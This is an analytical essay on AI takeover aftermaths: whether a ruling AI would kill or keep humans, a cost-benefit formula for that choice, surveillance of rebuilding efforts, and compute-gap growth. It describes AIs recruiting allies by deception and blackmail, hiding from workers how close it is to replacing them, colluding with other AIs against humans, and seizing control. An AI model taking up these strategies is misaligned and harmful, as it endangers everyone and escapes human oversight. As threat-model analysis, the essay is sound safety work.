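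An AI might also survive on salvage. Suppose everyone died and left one AI running on a solar-powered accelerator, with two robots it could control. The robots could collect more chips and panels, and build more robots from scrap. Going from one working accelerator to 40 million takes about 25 doublings, or six years if each takes three months. Solar panels can last about 30 years, so the AI wouldn't need the grid. It would still have to rebuild chipmaking, but it would have no population to feed and could wait for slow machines to do the work. This is a serious answer to the claim that killing everyone is suicide, but a weaker answer to the claim that it is a bad gamble, because the AI would be giving up a working industry for a plan that could fail if both robots broke.

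For the first few years, the AI's easiest solution is to keep people working. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, lists ways AIs could recruit human allies, including deception, blackmail and honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. AI Impacts replies that winning over everyone in the world with the relevant skills is much harder than winning over a small chosen group. But after a takeover, most of these people would need little persuading, since they too would need electricity and food. French factories and railways kept running under German occupation, and much of their output went to Germany.

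Karnofsky's argument relies on the AI having a very large number of copies. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, this implies a training run of about 10³¹ operations. Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with runs of no more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 100,000 times less and enough to run only about 3,000 copies for a year. If each copy needed a whole H100, the world's entire stock could run about 40 million. These could do as many hours of office work as 170 million people, but they would need robots or human helpers for physical work such as replacing a pump. An AI that took over with the hardware of 2026 would therefore need human labour more than Karnofsky's estimate suggests.

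### What dependence does for the survivors

A ruling AI that cared only about its own interests would gain by killing everyone if

G + p × L > V + K

where G is the cost of guarding people, p is the chance that they build a dangerous counter-AI anyway, L is what the AI would lose if they did, V is the value of their work and K is the cost of killing them, including the damage from fighting. Just after a takeover, V may be nearly everything the AI has, because its computers would stop without human workers. It can't lose more than everything to a rival either. Unless guarding people were very expensive or a successful rival almost certain, killing everyone would make no sense.

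As robots take over the work, V falls towards zero. G and p may also fall as the AI grows. If they become as small as Christiano expects, the result depends on K and on any slight preferences the AI has. The dangerous period would be when the AI no longer needed people but was not yet strong enough to ignore them.

This makes aftermath A, in which people and industry are intact under AI rule, more likely after a takeover by a weak AI than you would expect from the danger the AI faces. But a weak AI also has more reason to kill people to win or keep power, as Greenblatt argues for Redwood Research. Together, these two effects could lead to a war in which the AI tries to spare power stations and fabs but not cities in general. The result would be closer to aftermath B, in which industry is partly in ruins.

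The protection is also uneven. An AI that needs power engineers and chipmakers has to keep them alive, along with the farmers, doctors and suppliers they depend on. It has much less need for the few thousand people who can train large models, because it can do that work itself, and it has the most reason to fear them. Survivors in aftermath A might therefore have excellent factories but nobody free to design a counter-AI.

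Intact industry would give people some advantages. Engineers would stay in practice, fabs would keep producing chips, and the AI couldn't punish a whole workforce without hurting itself. But people would also be exposed, because the AI would run the software in the same factories and power stations and know what each one was supposed to produce. Its monitoring would be closest where people had the most access to what they needed to build a rival.

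Their bargaining power would also last only until robots could replace them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to resist an industrial expansion, and workers who saw robots learning their jobs would have a similar reason to act early. The AI would therefore have a reason to hide how close it was to replacing them.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* analyses the conflict before a takeover as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though a fight would harm both. It proposes changing those incentives by giving AIs certain legal rights. If AIs could own property and make contracts, for example, peaceful trade might be worth more to both sides than a fight. After a takeover, however, no court could hold the ruling AI to a contract, so trade would protect people only while they could sell something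 the AI couldn't make more cheaply.

### Whether rebuilding could go unnoticed

Researchers have studied a similar problem for international agreements on AI, where each government would want to know that the others were not secretly training forbidden models. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a system with three parts. Accelerators would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records that let an inspector check how they had trained those weights. Governments would track the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect many unregistered chips. The system would not cover consumer devices. A ruling AI could impose a similar system without anybody's consent.

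A large computing project is detectable from its electricity use, heat, purchases and staff. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building.

| Project | Power and heat | Unusual equipment | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a small model | Under 1 kW | One desktop machine | One or two |
| Running Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 45 kW | 32 H100s | A handful |
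| Training on 1,000 accelerators | 1.4 MW, as much as 1,200 American homes | Accelerators and fast switches | 20–200 |
| Training on 100,000 accelerators | 140 MW, as much as 120,000 homes | A large data centre and its transformers | 200 or more |
| Making 28 nm chips | Up to 65 MW for a large fab | Immersion lithography, pure gases, photoresist | 1,000–2,000, plus suppliers |

Even people without secret information can find the largest data centres. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company statements to build its database of 99 large sites. The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them, so the database doesn't show how easily a hidden site could be found. Epoch AI could learn much less about the chips smuggled into China, because it had to rely on trade records and reports about dealers and couldn't count the buildings where the chips ended up.

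Secret projects have a mixed record. China kept its EUV laboratory in Shenzhen secret, but in the year the team finished its prototype, Reuters described the machine, the staff and the working methods. Iraq ran a large uranium-enrichment programme in the 1980s while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. They discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Those inspectors could visit only a few places and relied partly on what Iraq told them. A ruling AI would have neither limitation if it controlled the country's power meters, telephones and satellites.

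In aftermath A, the AI would therefore very likely notice a large training run or an unauthorised fab. In B, many of the AI's sensors might be broken too, but it would have fewer working power stations and chip factories to watch. In C, survivors would be even easier to spot if the AI was looking, since a town with electric light might be the only one for hundreds of kilometres.

A counter-AI could also reveal its makers to the ruling AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, noted that many safety schemes rely on one AI to police the others, which offers little protection if all of them want a takeover and can coordinate. If survivors restarted a model, it might likewise side with the ruling AI over them.

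The small projects in the table might escape notice, particularly in a damaged world, but they would also threaten a ruling AI the least. A desktop model that explains how to repair a pump poses no threat. Training a serious rival would take a project large enough to attract attention.

### A gap that grows every year

Secrecy wouldn't help much if the ruling AI kept growing while survivors rebuilt. If its computing power grows by a factor g each year and the survivors' by a factor s, the ratio between them after t years is

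gap(t) = gap(0) × (g / s)ᵗ

The table shows how much the gap would grow if the survivors' computing power stayed the same.

| Yearly growth of the ruling AI's compute | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 7 times |
| Doubling | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 2.6-fold, the recent rate | 120 times | 200 million times |

If the AI doubles its computing power every year while survivors spend 20 years rebuilding, the ratio between its computing power and theirs grows about a millionfold. An AI with 40 million H100-equivalents would start with 40,000 times as much computing power as survivors with 1,000, and after 20 years it would have about 40 billion times as much. If the survivors' new fab then let them double their own computing power every year, the ratio would stop growing, but they would never catch up.

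The ruling AI probably couldn't sustain this growth for 20 years on Earth with today's chips. A million times the present stock of chips would draw about 59,000 terawatts, a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The heat would make Earth uninhabitable, so the growth would threaten people long before the AI had to worry about their computers. Better chips would help a lot. Computation per watt tripled in the four years from the A100 to the B200, doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, the million-fold expansion would take about 230 terawatts, nearly 12 times what humanity uses now. The AI could perhaps put some of the chips in space.

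The ruling AI would also need working fabs. If a hard-fought takeover had wrecked them, its stock of accelerators would shrink like everyone else's, and it would have to solve the same lithography and photoresist problems. In that version of aftermath B, the gap between the AI and the surviving humans might hardly change for years. The first side to restore a 28 nm line would gain an advantage, but the AI would start with more chips, more copies of its best engineers and probably most of the surviving machines.

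It is hard to say what a million-fold gap in computing power would mean in a conflict. Chess programs offer a rough comparison. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points, a plausible figure for programs that aren't already near perfect, 20 doublings add 1,000. The standard rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(1,000/400)) ≈ 0.003

or about one point in 300 games. But chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board. In a real conflict, the ruling AI would start with nearly all the pieces, while survivors might know something that it didn't.

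Software is the most plausible exception to the rule that the larger side wins, because an attacker may need to find only one serious flaw. Finding one doesn't always take a large cluster, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox by the open-weight model GLM 5.3 show. However, the ruling AI could use its much greater computing power to search its own software for flaws first. It would be most vulnerable early on, while it still depended on old human systems it hadn't had time to check or replace.

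### When the AI could leave people alone

If no small group could do the ruling AI serious damage, its lead alone would be enough to protect it. People could then run whatever models they liked, and the AI would have no more reason to stop them than a modern army has to confiscate bows and arrows. Christiano's estimate describes this situation. Soares could reply that a small superintelligence, unlike a bow, might invent something its larger rival had missed. This becomes less likely as the lead grows, since the ruling AI would have had more time and far more computing power to look for the same inventions.

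An AI with a smaller lead could rely on preventing people from getting new chips. This would be much easier than guarding 8 billion people, because a handful of companies own the fabs for advanced chips, and even fewer supply the lithography machines those fabs need. The AI could also build controls like Shavit's into every new accelerator. Older accelerators would remain a problem for a while, since about 15% to 85% of them would still work after 20 years, depending on how fast they failed. Prevention would therefore work slowly, but the remaining chips would matter less each year as the ruling AI grew.

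Detecting a rebuilding effort helps the ruling AI only if it has time to respond. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290 days on 1,000 accelerators, so if the AI noticed it in the first few months, it could cut off the power without harming anyone. Survivors could restart a saved model in hours, which might be too fast for any response. But the saved model would date from before the takeover, and the ruling AI would already have beaten or surpassed models like it.

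None of these measures would be perfect. If people had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of building a rival AI despite them, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% over 1,000 years and 63% over 10,000. Killing everyone would reduce this to zero, as Soares could fairly say. But most of the danger to the ruling AI would come in the first few decades, because a rival that appeared after 1,000 years would face an AI with a thousand years' head start.

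Humans' prospects of rebuilding change if several AIs share power. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, because moving even a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of the resources. People with chips or factories might be useful allies to one side and targets for the other. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects rival AIs to cooperate against humans anyway, and compares them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else. Those powers often armed local allies, but the allies seldom kept their independence after the war.
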